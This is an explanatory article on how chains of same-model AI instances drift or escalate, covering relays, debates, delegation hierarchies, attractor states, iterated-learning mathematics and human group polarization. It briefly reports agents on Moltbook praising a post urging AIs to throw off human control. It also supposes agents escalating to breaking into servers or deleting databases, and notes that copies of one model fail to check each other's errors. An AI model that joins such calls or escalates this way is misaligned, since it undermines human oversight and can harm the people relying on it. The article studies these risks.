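# Drift and Escalation in Exchanges Between Instances of One Language Model

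## How instances of one model exchange messages, and what can change along the way

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and developers increasingly let the copies write to one another as conversation partners, debate opponents, or members of a team that divides up a job. Each running copy is an *instance*. It has its own record of what it has read and written, and it shares no memory with the other copies except what a person or program passes to it. A *chain* is a series of exchanges in which one instance's output becomes a second instance's input, and the second's output then goes to a third or back to the first.

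A model may have a tendency too slight to notice in a single reply, such as agreeing too readily or leaving out a qualification. If the next instance starts from that reply and has the same tendency, the effect can add up over dozens of exchanges. *Drift* is any change in content or behaviour, in any direction, that accumulates this way. Researchers disagree about whether it leads to bland repetition, to extremes, or in a direction that depends on the task and its pressures.

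### Fixed weights, changing text

Apart from some randomness in the choice of words, an instance's behaviour depends on the model's weights and its *context*. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in a statement reposted by Simon Willison (2024) that the model file never changes and every server loads the same one. Clinton added that he saw nowhere for drift to happen. He meant drift in the model itself, and he was right. Drift in a chain enters through the context, which is all the text an instance has before it when it writes, including standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), earlier messages, documents and search results.

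Context can do some of the work of training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, gave an exact account of this for the transformer, the design behind large language models. A transformer passes each word through a stack of blocks. In every block an attention layer mixes in information from the rest of the context, and an ordinary neural network then works on the result. Write a for the attention layer's output when the word stands alone, a′ for its output when the context precedes the word, and W for the first weight matrix of the network that follows. With the context present, the network computes Wa′. It would compute exactly the same thing without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where

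ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), the very difference that the context made. Among all the changes to W that have this effect, ΔW is the smallest. The hardware never carries out the update. It also differs from word to word, and it vanishes with the context. Since the equivalence holds for any context at all, useful or useless, it leaves open how far a given conversation moves a model and in which direction.

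In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after an activity that filled up the context. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted at a rate of 54.7% and those of Claude Sonnet 4 at 24.9%. In tasks where picking one tool over another implied a stance, the two models shifted about equally, at 40.6% and 40.0%, so a model's stated position is only a rough guide to its behavior. Contexts without an opponent mostly had weaker effects. Reading long political texts shifted Grok 4's stated positions at a rate of 27.2%, and a session of web research shifted GPT-5's at only 1.7%, though these runs used different questions, so the comparison is loose. The debaters came from different model families and each was trying to persuade the other.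 The figures therefore give an idea of how far context can move a model whose weights do not change, but they do not measure how copies of one model affect each other.

A *disposition* is a stable tendency in how a model acts, such as agreeableness, caution or willingness to break rules. Training puts dispositions into the weights, but the context affects how strongly the model expresses them. That expression can therefore change along a chain of instances even though they all have the same weights.

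### Turns and hops

A *turn* is one message in a conversation between instances that both keep the history. A *hop* is one handover of a message to a fresh instance that sees only that message.

Suppose an instance writes, "The update can go out on Friday if the client has signed off." Twenty turns later its partner may be treating Friday as settled, but the condition is still in both contexts and either instance can return to it. Suppose instead that the message goes to a fresh instance that is asked to shorten it, and this instance passes on, "The update goes out on Friday." Later instances cannot recover the condition and have no sign that anything is missing.

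Turns have a different weakness, because each output depends on everything since the start. After twenty turns of compliments, each instance has all twenty in its context, and they all influence the twenty-first. In a series of hops, each output depends on the text just before it, so a mood has to survive in that text to affect the next one. Drift will probably look different in the two cases, and a result about hops may not hold for turns.

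### Five arrangements

The loosest way to connect instances is *free conversation*. The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes a typical set-up. Researchers connected two instances and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The chain consists of turns, and at each turn an instance sees the prompt and everything either instance has written so far. An open-ended conversation between two instances of the same model, with no human taking part, is called a *self-interaction*. Because the prompt gives almost no direction, these conversations are a good place to look for the model's own leanings. Conversations between instances of Claude Opus 4 usually ended in mutual gratitude and spiritual themes.

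In a *relay*, every step is a hop. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, borrowed the design from experiments on how stories change as people retell them. The first instance receives a human-written text and is asked to rephrase it, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Each later instance receives only the same task and the text its predecessor produced. Perez and colleagues write this as textᵢ₊₁ = LLM(task, textᵢ). They ran it for 50 hops, which they call generations, five times from each of 20 starting texts, on six models.

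In a *debate*, the instances again take turns, but each has an assigned role. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of instances discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one as supporter and the other as opponent. Each instance sees its role, a few ready-made reasons for its side, a neutral opening statement and the whole exchange so far. The two contexts therefore overlap almost completely but differ in the instructions. Ko and Geiping also ran a version in which both instances were plain "discussants", which makes it possible to separate the effect of the roles from that of talking at length.

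A *population* is a larger number of instances on a network or around a shared board. Its instances may all see different things, because each has its own task and history and reads whatever messages its neighbours send or it happens to find on the board. One post can reach hundreds of readers, and an instance can read posts from many others before it writes anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent (a model that acts through tools rather than only answering), supports populations in the form of agent teams. According to Anthropic's documentation, team members keep separate contexts, share a task list and message each other directly. Populations can also form unintentionally. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that traded messages on an improvised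 board in July 2026.

The last arrangement is *delegation*, in which one agent assigns work to others. According to Anthropic's documentation, a new subagent in Claude Code usually starts without the parent's conversation. It has its own system prompt and tools, but the parent passes on only the prompt it writes for the job. The subagent may then read dozens of files and returns only its final message, which the parent may condense again for the user. A "fork", however, copies the parent's whole conversation. A parent can also resume an earlier subagent with its history intact, after which the two are closer to exchanging turns. Subagents can start other subagents, so a single request can grow into a tree of agents, or *delegation hierarchy*.

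In delegation, unlike in the other arrangements, only messages from the directing instance to its subagents carry authority. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a Claude instance directing subagents acts as their operator or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. What they send back is information and does not bind it. This is a norm, not a finding about how instances behave. If instances follow it, a subagent receives a distorted message from the directing instance as an instruction, whereas the directing instance is free to doubt a distorted report from a subagent.

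Real systems mix these forms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some of the company's training and evaluation runs, in which models can delegate work to other agents, as in a hierarchy, and those agents can then communicate among themselves, as in a population.

### Sameness, a distinctive end state, and harm

"Drift" covers several outcomes that people often confuse. The mildest is loss of variety, in which texts that began very different become similar. In the relays of Perez and colleagues, a classifier scored each text for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. The scores quickly shrank to a narrow peak around zero, so the texts lost nearly all their variety on that measure by becoming inoffensive.

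A chain may also converge on one distinctive state. An *attractor* is a state that chains from many different starting points move toward and then stay in. Perez and colleagues measure attraction on a scale from 0, where there is no pull, to 1, where the starting text has no influence on the end. Ko and Geiping found that when copies of one model debated each other, their last messages fell in a region characteristic of that model; copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, kept commenting on the conversation itself. (They call such regions "attractor-like", which is sensibly cautious, since twenty turns can hardly show that a chain would stay there.) The end regions were not extreme. In debates without assigned sides, each model's answers to an opinion questionnaire settled at a level of their own and did not climb steadily toward either end of the scale.

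*Escalation* is drift toward more extreme, riskier or more harmful positions or actions. As the examples above show, a chain's outputs can become more alike or reach a distinctive end state without escalating. Escalation can also happen without either. If one chain in a hundred ends with an agent breaking into a server while the other ninety-nine finish their work, that chain has escalated even though there is no attractor. Measuring only how similar a chain's outputs become therefore doesn't show whether they become dangerous.

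### Why it matters that the instances share a model

Most of the above would apply to a chain of different models. Using a single model adds a difficulty, because the instance reading a message is likely to share the blind spots of the instance that wrote it.

The clearest figures come from questions with known answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi estimation, the rough guessing of quantities one doesn't know offhand. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The random part of each answer was independent, but answers from the same model shared a bias on each question. By the standard formula, N answers whose errors correlate at ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1. Thirty answers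 from different models would be worth only about 1.7.

Copies of a more capable model still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model each infer what a teammate was doing in cooperative tasks. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies misread the same teammate fell less, from 16% to 9%, whereas independent errors would have brought it down to 0.15%. All three copies therefore shared a larger proportion of the stronger model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across different models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if both were accurate overall, or if they had the same developer or underlying architecture.

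Whether shared errors do damage depends on how the work is organised. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time. If the second is there to catch the first's errors, the job fails only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time when errors are independent and 20% when they are fully shared. If the job fails when either judgement is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones, so sharing errors is an advantage. An instance that reviews its predecessor's output is an example of the first case, so it is a poor check on the errors the model is prone to.

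In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents on the same underlying model tended to succeed and fail together, and letting agents communicate in a chain or a debate often made their results more correlated than when they answered separately. The effect varied with the type of question and was much stronger on trivia than on school mathematics. Because copies run on the same weights, it is reasonable to infer that they also share dispositions, and so fail to check each other's excess enthusiasm or appetite for risk, but all four studies measured only wrong answers.

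### Three views of where chains end up

One view is that a chain settles on the model's *prior*, meaning what it tends to produce when the input does little to determine the output. Another view, from the blogger Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), is that feeding a model's output back to it makes tiny biases accumulate, so a chain can end far beyond anything the model would write in a single reply. Others think drift depends on the goals, pressures and instructions in the context, and expect the same model to drift toward caution in one job and toward rule-breaking in another.

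## The view that chains settle on what the model already favours

The best argument for this view comes from research, older than large language models, on how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. The starting text enters a chain only once, whereas the model's leanings (its prior) affect every step, so after enough steps the leanings should outweigh the starting text. Two chains that begin with very different texts should then both end up at the prior.

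### Iterated learning

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a version of this view. They studied *iterated learning*, in which a learner sees some data, infers a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses it to produce new data for the next learner. For a child learning a language, the data are sentences and the hypothesis is a grammar. Each learner sees only what the previous one produced.

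The learners in the proof follow Bayes' rule. Before seeing anything, they give each hypothesis h a probability P(h), the prior. They also know how likely someone who holds h is to produce any particular data d, which is P(d|h). After seeing d, they revise their probability for h to the posterior

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

where P(d) is the overall probability of d, averaged over the hypotheses. The posterior leaves open which hypothesis a learner then acts on. A *sampler* chooses at random in proportion to the posterior, and so picks a hypothesis with a posterior of 80% in 80% of cases. A *maximizer* always picks the likeliest one.

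To see why samplers end up at the prior, imagine a great many chains running side by side. Suppose that at some point the share of learners holding each hypothesis happens to equal the prior. A fraction P(d) of them will then send the message d. Among the senders of d, the fraction who hold h is P(h|d), because that is what Bayes' rule calculates. But a sampler who reads d adopts h with exactly this probability. The readers of each message therefore hold h in the same proportion as its senders did, and the overall share doesn't change:

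Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible messages d.

So chains that reach the prior stay there. By a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one, they also reach it from any start if two conditions hold. It must be possible to get from every hypothesis to every other, and the chain must not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm. The prior is then the only distribution on which the chain can settle. The length and clarity of the messages affect how quickly a chain gets there, but not where it ends up. If the first condition fails, a chain can enter what Griffiths and Kalish call a "sink", a state it never leaves, and its starting point may determine which one it enters.

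### A worked example

Suppose a chain of learners passes along messages about whether a client is satisfied. Their prior is 0.7 for "satisfied" and 0.3 for "unhappy". Each message suggests one or the other, and 35% suggest the wrong one.

After a message suggesting "satisfied", a sampler compares 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 with 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, so the posterior for "satisfied" is 81%. After a message suggesting "unhappy", it compares 0.245 with 0.195, and the posterior for "satisfied" is still 56%. Averaged over the messages a sender might write, the probability of switching at each hop is 0.277 for a chain at "satisfied" and 0.646 for a chain at "unhappy". The share of chains at "satisfied" therefore settles at 0.646 / (0.646 + 0.277) = 70%, which is the prior. Even if every chain starts at "unhappy", 65% are at "satisfied" after one hop and almost exactly 70% after two.

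A maximizer, by contrast, concludes that the client is satisfied whatever the message, because even a message suggesting "unhappy" leaves "satisfied" ahead, by 0.245 to 0.195. A 70% lean towards "satisfied" therefore puts 100% of chains there from the first hop onward.

If only 20% of messages mislead, samplers again settle at 70%, though more slowly (from an all-"unhappy" start they reach 48%, 63% and 68% in the first three hops). For maximizers, a message suggesting "unhappy" now favours "unhappy" by 0.24 to 0.14, so they adopt whichever hypothesis the message suggests. Their chains switch hypotheses whenever a message misleads, which is equally likely in either direction, so they settle at 50%. Any prior from just above 50% to just below 80% would give the same result. Maximizers change from one regime to the other when the error rate crosses 30%, the prior of the less favoured hypothesis.

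Vague messages increase the influence of a maximizer's prior, because when a message fits both hypotheses equally well, the maximizer chooses the one its prior favours. If half the messages were like this and a fifth of the rest were misleading, the formula in Griffiths and Kalish implies that maximizers would choose the favoured hypothesis 86% of the time.

According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths argued in 2007 that transmission can turn a weak learning bias into a feature of nearly every human language, so the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows in the outcome. Similarly, a language model may have only a slight preference for a state even if every chain ends in it.

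### Temperature and the limits of the analogy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the program draws words according to the model's own probabilities, which resembles sampling. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the most likely word, which resembles maximizing. By analogy, many chains run at temperature 1 should reproduce the spread of the model's leanings, while low-temperature chains should either settle on something the model favours or, if the messages are clear enough, stay close to where they began. The parallel is rough because picking the most likely word at each step need not produce the most likely text, let alone the most likely hypothesis.

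Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models repeatedly rephrase the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news stories. When the program always chose the most likely next word, chains soon began to repeat themselves. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, however, GPT-4o-mini was still producing new wordings after 450 rephrasings in 66% to 76% of chains, depending on the type of text, and the chains had not reached a stable distribution after 500. So even when a chain's wording would eventually converge, it can take too long to matter in practice.

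The proof applies to language models only if they treat their context roughly as a Bayesian learner treats data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that the result carries over under this condition. The proof also requires all learners to share a prior, which is true of instances with the same weights and prompt but only loosely true of people.

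Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, relied on the assumption that chains settle on a model's prior to measure the priors of GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 was given a man's age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 was asked again in a fresh prompt. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains for 12 hops at temperature 1, and across most of their tasks the results closely resembled the priors that psychologists had found in people. In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in a hundred more, and the program made ten new flips at the predicted rate. Most of these chains drifted toward a coin that nearly always landed heads or nearly always landed tails. Experiments with people had found the same pattern,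 so Zhu and Griffiths took it to be GPT-4's prior.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose a model repeats the proportion it sees, predicting 60 heads in a hundred after 6 in ten. Each round's ten new flips will move the number up or down by chance until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Every chain ends at an extreme even though the model has no preference for extremes. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior" and detect it by varying the starting point, since a true prior should appear whatever the start. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, even at temperature 1, because where its chains ended depended on where they began, as copying predicts. Chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended around 50% heads from every start. All six models, including GPT-4o-mini, passed on the lifespan task. The same model can therefore act like a sampler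 on one question and follow a nearly fixed rule on another, and you can't tell which from the temperature setting.

The proof also assumes that each learner sees only the last message, so it fits relays better than conversations.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two versions

Two experiments on language models give this view much of its empirical support. The first, on wording, is reported in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts were 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, and eight models were tested on the English sentences. The wording alternated between two versions rather than moving further and further from the original. In one chain about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it "serves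 as a safeguard", then "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again.

Their main measure compares each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier. The score is 1 minus the average edit distance between them over the chain. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means a perfect two-step cycle. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. An ordinary paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from its original, which would give a score of 0.32.

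The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when the prompt changed at random and when four different models took turns. Raising the temperature made the texts more varied, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, though swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When the model also saw the previous paraphrase and had to avoid it, a three-step cycle appeared.

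Wang and colleagues explain this partly by self-reinforcement. As a chain goes on, the model assigns a higher probability to each new paraphrase, and its candidate wordings become less varied. They also explain it by the fact that paraphrasing is reversible. A good paraphrase can be paraphrased back into the original, so the model can always return to an earlier wording. Other reversible tasks, such as translating a text and translating it back, produced similar cycles.

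At every round the model wrote ten candidates, and Wang and colleagues passed the most probable one to the next round, so the chain came close to maximizing probability at each step. When they passed along a random candidate instead, the cycles weakened.

The experiment is good evidence that chains settle, but weaker evidence that they lose their starting point. A sentence about the filibuster is still about the filibuster after 15 rounds, because the task requires it, though the human author's choice of words disappears. Each text falls into its own cycle, so there are as many end states as starting meanings. The proof's two conditions for convergence both fail, because chains can't get from one meaning to another and they alternate in a fixed rhythm.

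### Long conversations that stop covering new ground

The second experiment lets the subject matter vary too. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three instances of one model together without a task, a topic or roles. They prompted each instance that it was in an infinite space without rules and could do as it liked. Each could use the recent conversation and search older exchanges. They did three runs of 1,000 rounds with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

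Kong and colleagues divided the transcripts into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They measured how far each run had moved from its first block and how far apart different runs of the same model were. As a check, two other models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances, and their ratings agreed well with the distances. Kong and colleagues use "semantic collapse" to mean that runs cover an ever narrower range of meanings and that separate runs differ little.

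The instances kept using new words but soon introduced few new ideas. In the last 500 rounds, the average distance in meaning from the first ten rounds was only 0.192, where 0 means no measured difference. Reddit discussions were more varied in content than model-written discussions of the same length on the same topics.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Some changed the settings or the prompt, such as removing the memory or assigning each instance the biography of a famous scholar. Others mixed different models, added instances, or injected random material every 30 rounds. None reliably restored a wide range of coherent meanings. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 about 36 times as large, but the text's distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 because the text had become incoherent. Training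 a model to be diverse pushed its runs further apart, but only because each run repeated different nonsense. With three runs per condition, the experiment could easily miss a modest benefit, so it is stronger evidence against an easy fix than against a partial one.

Kong and colleagues favour the explanation that the narrowing comes from feedback through the context, in which whatever appears frequently becomes more likely to appear again and rare words disappear. When they replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B, parts of the network that look up earlier patterns and continue them grew more active over time. They offer this as a candidate mechanism and do not claim to have shown that collapse is inevitable. Two popular alternatives did poorly. The narrowing continued when they suppressed a model's tendency to agree, cutting a measure of compliance by 58%, and it also continued in "uncensored"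 models, which hobbyists had retrained to refuse less. A single instance talking to itself levelled off in a similar way, so the effect doesn't need a partner.

Some findings closely fit the view that chains settle on what the model already favours. A classifier trained on shorter runs could still tell which of the five models had written a late passage. It gave the correct model an average probability of 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.72 for the least recognisable model, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Each model's output therefore narrows toward a region of its own, much as it does when copies of one model debate. Relay experiments, in which chains that start from different texts grow more alike, are also consistent with this view.

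The experiment is a poor test of whether a chain loses its starting point, because a run without a topic has hardly any starting point to lose. The model itself generates the first ten rounds, so a run that stays near them may have been near the prior all along. When runs did differ at the outset, the differences could last. At temperature 0, where the runs differed only in the instances' randomly assigned names, runs of Phi-4 were on average 0.45 from one another, while each had moved only 0.15 from its own beginning. This looks more like the behaviour of a maximizer that stays near its starting point than that of a sampler that returns to the prior.

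### A prior can contain extremes

Even if chains do settle on the prior, they may not settle on something mild, because the proof holds whatever the hypotheses are. If a model gives a reckless plan a prior of 1%, samplers will be pursuing it in 1% of chains at any late hop. If successive hops were independent, a chain of 100 hops would have a 63% chance of passing through the plan at least once. This may do no harm when the instances are only talking, since the chain moves on. But if an agent deletes a database while pursuing the plan, the chain has entered a sink, a state it can't leave. Lowering the temperature should make rare plans rarer, but it also makes the model's favourite plan nearly universal, which is safe only if that plan is safe.

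The coin chains end with a heavily biased coin, which has two proposed explanations. Zhu and Griffiths argue that the model's prior already favours the extremes, while Cui and Yu argue that repetition can drive a model there even without such a preference. An operator who sees only the end of the chain can't tell which explanation is correct.

Instances of one model may have different priors if their prompts differ. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, chains that mixed learners with different biases came to express the stronger biases. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports this result under the phrase "extremists win". Those learners were idealised, but one strongly slanted system prompt among several neutral ones creates a comparable mixture.

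Holders of the view can accept all of this and say that the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 were that model's prior coming out, strange as it was. But this reply lets any end state count as the prior once someone has seen it. To be testable, the view needs a measurement of the prior that doesn't come from the end of the chain. One could sample thousands of single replies to a nearly empty prompt, then start chains from widely different texts and check whether their end states show the same mix as the single replies. If a state turns up in one reply in a thousand but at the end of nine chains in ten, the model is not behaving like a sampler returning to its prior, and something along the chain must be magnifying the preference.

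## The view that repeated exchange amplifies small leanings

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten uses images to show how a chain of outputs might magnify a slight preference. The artist Gene Kogan gave ChatGPT the "Distracted Boyfriend" meme, a photograph of a man turning to look at a passing woman, and asked for the same photo five seconds in the future. He repeated the request with each new image, hundreds of times. At first the scene developed plausibly, with slight distortions. By the end, everyone in the picture was a monstrous caricature of a black person and all the other content had disappeared. The same thing happens when someone asks ChatGPT only to reproduce the image each time, so the instruction about the future does not cause the change.

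Alexander supposes the model has a very slight bias toward making images more diverse. Developers may have added it to correct the tendency of early image generators to draw nearly everyone as white, or it may come from the training data. The bias hardly shows in one image. But each image starts from the one before, so the changes add up, and once the people are black, the only way to go further in the same direction is to exaggerate their features. The example is good evidence that a chain of images can end far from anything the model draws in one step. It is weaker evidence that a diversity bias is the cause, since a copying error that slightly darkened every image would accumulate too.

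Alexander explains the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude in the same way. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and a character with those traits is, in his words, "kind of a hippie". Such a character is slightly inclined to bring up consciousness and bliss. This inclination doesn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but over hundreds of exchanges it comes to dominate the conversation. He expects this only "absent any grounding", when nothing outside the conversation keeps it on a subject, and he calls the explanation just a theory.

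### Agreement and mirroring

In the proposed mechanism, as Ko and Geiping describe it, each model reflects back a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. Escalation requires this intensification, because if each instance only matched its partner's warmth, the conversation would stay as warm as it began.

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish discussed Alexander's account. Bowman thought it "about right". He said that models learn during training to take conversations in a warmer and more open-hearted direction, and that doing so fifty times over produces mantras and spiral emojis. Fish found it unsurprising that two copies would go to some extreme, but he was surprised that it was nearly always the same one, given how many tendencies Claude has. He tentatively guessed that the tendency behind it is slightly stronger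 than the others.

A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, attributes more of the drift to the conversation itself. Each message may be slightly simpler, more confident, more concerned with the conversation, or harder to contradict than the last. Two agreeable partners would then drift toward statements such as "everything is one", which neither has any reason to dispute.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a less peaceful example from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent called WinWard published a post titled "Wake the Machine", which urged AIs to throw off human control. Other agents praised it, and some turned it into a call to join the cause. The paper calls this a "sycophancy loop" and argues that, in a closed group, agreeing with earlier messages and exaggerating them causes the least friction. One thread can't show how often this happens, and the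 agents on such a site may not all run on the same model.

Agreement may explain why a conversation keeps moving in one direction, but not which direction it takes. Conversations between copies of one model end in recognisably different places from those between copies of another, which wouldn't happen if agreement alone set the direction. The amplification view therefore still depends on each model having leanings of its own.

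### A simple feedback model

A small piece of arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. It is an illustration and doesn't come from measurements. Suppose a number records how strongly a message leans in some direction, with 0 for neutral, and each turn changes it by the rule

next leaning = b + g × present leaning

Here b is the small push that the model adds with each message, and g is how much of the existing leaning carries over into the next message. With b = 0.02, a neutral start and g = 0.8, the leaning levels off at 0.10, because 0.08 of that carries over and the push adds back 0.02. If g = 1, the leaning grows by 0.02 every turn and reaches 0.6 after 30 turns. If g = 1.1, it grows by more each turn and reaches about 3.3 after 30 turns.

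When g is below 1, a persistent bias accumulates, as Alexander says, but the leaning levels off at b / (1 − g). For g = 0.8, that limit is five times the push in a single message. A persistent bias therefore leads to a runaway, in which the leaning grows at an increasing rate, only if g exceeds 1.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart in a short experiment. After 30 turns, g = 0.99 gives a leaning of 0.52 and g = 1.01 gives 0.70. After 300 turns, the figures are 1.9 and about 38. The model may also explain Fish's puzzle. If two tendencies get the same push of 0.02, but g is 1.05 for one and 1.10 for the other, they reach 4.2 and 23 after 50 turns. A modest difference in g is therefore enough for one tendency to dominate.

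g can't stay above 1 forever, because a message can only be so spiritual or so reckless. What matters is the range of leanings over which g exceeds 1. If that range begins at neutral, chains will drift away from neutral on their own. If g is below 1 for small leanings and above 1 for larger ones, most chains will stay mild, but one strong message could cause a chain to escalate.

### Group polarization in people

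Psychologists have known since the 1960s that discussion can make people more extreme. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes the original experiments, in which James Stoner gave management students twelve dilemmas about risk. In one, a man with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students said how likely the company had to be to succeed before he should move. They answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, then answered privately again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had typically chosen beforehand. Of the final private answers, 39% were riskier than the student's first answer, 16% were more cautious and 45% were the same.

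This looked like a general tendency toward risk until discussing other dilemmas, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain, made groups more cautious. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni found that discussion strengthened French students' favourable view of Charles de Gaulle and their unfavourable view of Americans. These are examples of *group polarization*, in which discussion moves a group to a more extreme position on the side it already favoured. The shift is usually moderate. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, on a scale from 0 to 8, a group with a median of 6 will usually settle on 7, and one with a median of 3 will usually settle on 2. In Stoner's data, groups that started further from the middle moved more, as they would if g were above 1.

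There are two main explanations. According to the *persuasive arguments* theory, people shift because they hear new reasons for what they already thought. Each person knows only some of the arguments on an issue, and in a group that leans one way, most of the arguments that come up favour that side. People shift even when they read the arguments without learning anyone's position, which supports this theory. According to the *social comparison* theory, people like to see themselves as a little ahead of the average in the direction their group admires, so they become bolder when they discover that others are as bold as they are. In support of this, people shift when they learn only the others' positions, though about half as much as after a discussion. Isenberg's 1986 review found substantial evidence for both theories.

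When a group is split into two opposing camps, social comparison theory implies that discussion should move the camps further apart. Persuasive arguments theory implies that it should bring them together, because each camp hears reasons it hadn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students in which the camps moved strongly toward each other, an effect much larger than the ordinary polarization in the same experiments. Discussion therefore doesn't always push people toward extremes, and it may make a group with real disagreement more moderate.

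A third mechanism is closer to what Alexander describes. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) tested whether people become more extreme just by stating their own opinions. They put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, on a schedule that varied how often each one stated an opinion on an issue independently of how often they heard one. Brauer and colleagues scored the final opinions from 0 for neutral to 14 for the most extreme. Each time a student stated an opinion, its score rose by an average of 0.09, so stating it six times added about half a point. Hearing opinions more often had no reliable effect. Each additional person a student heard from added 0.21, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

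Repetition had more effect in groups whose members used each other's arguments. Because that pattern came from only 16 groups, Brauer and colleagues tested it in a second study, telling some groups to use one another's arguments and others to avoid them. Repeating an opinion polarized students more in the groups that used each other's arguments. People can thus become more extreme when a partner repeats their own reasons back to them, even if they learn nothing new.

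### Why averaging can't produce an extreme

Some kinds of mutual influence do not amplify leanings. In a standard model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. If three people start out supporting a plan to degrees of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, their opinions will stay between 0.55 and 0.70 however many times they average them.

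Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, proved that under DeGroot's rule the total disagreement between neighbours never increases, even if people listen mostly to those who think like them. To get polarization, they added *biased assimilation*, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own side readily and to scrutinise evidence against it. In an experiment by Lord and colleagues, people with opposing views read the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides became more extreme.

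Let x be a reader's support for one side, from 0 to 1, and s the support expressed by whatever the reader hears. In the formula of Dandekar and colleagues, the reader multiplies the support it hears for that side by xᵝ and the support for the other side by (1 − x)ᵝ, where β measures the bias. If the reader gives no separate weight to its old opinion, its new opinion is

x′ = xᵝs / (xᵝs + (1 − x)ᵝ(1 − s))

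With β = 0, the reader adopts s. The effect of other values is easier to see in terms of odds, x / (1 − x). The new odds are the old odds raised to the power β, times the odds of s. Taking logarithms gives the feedback model's rule, with the source's leaning as b and the bias β as g.

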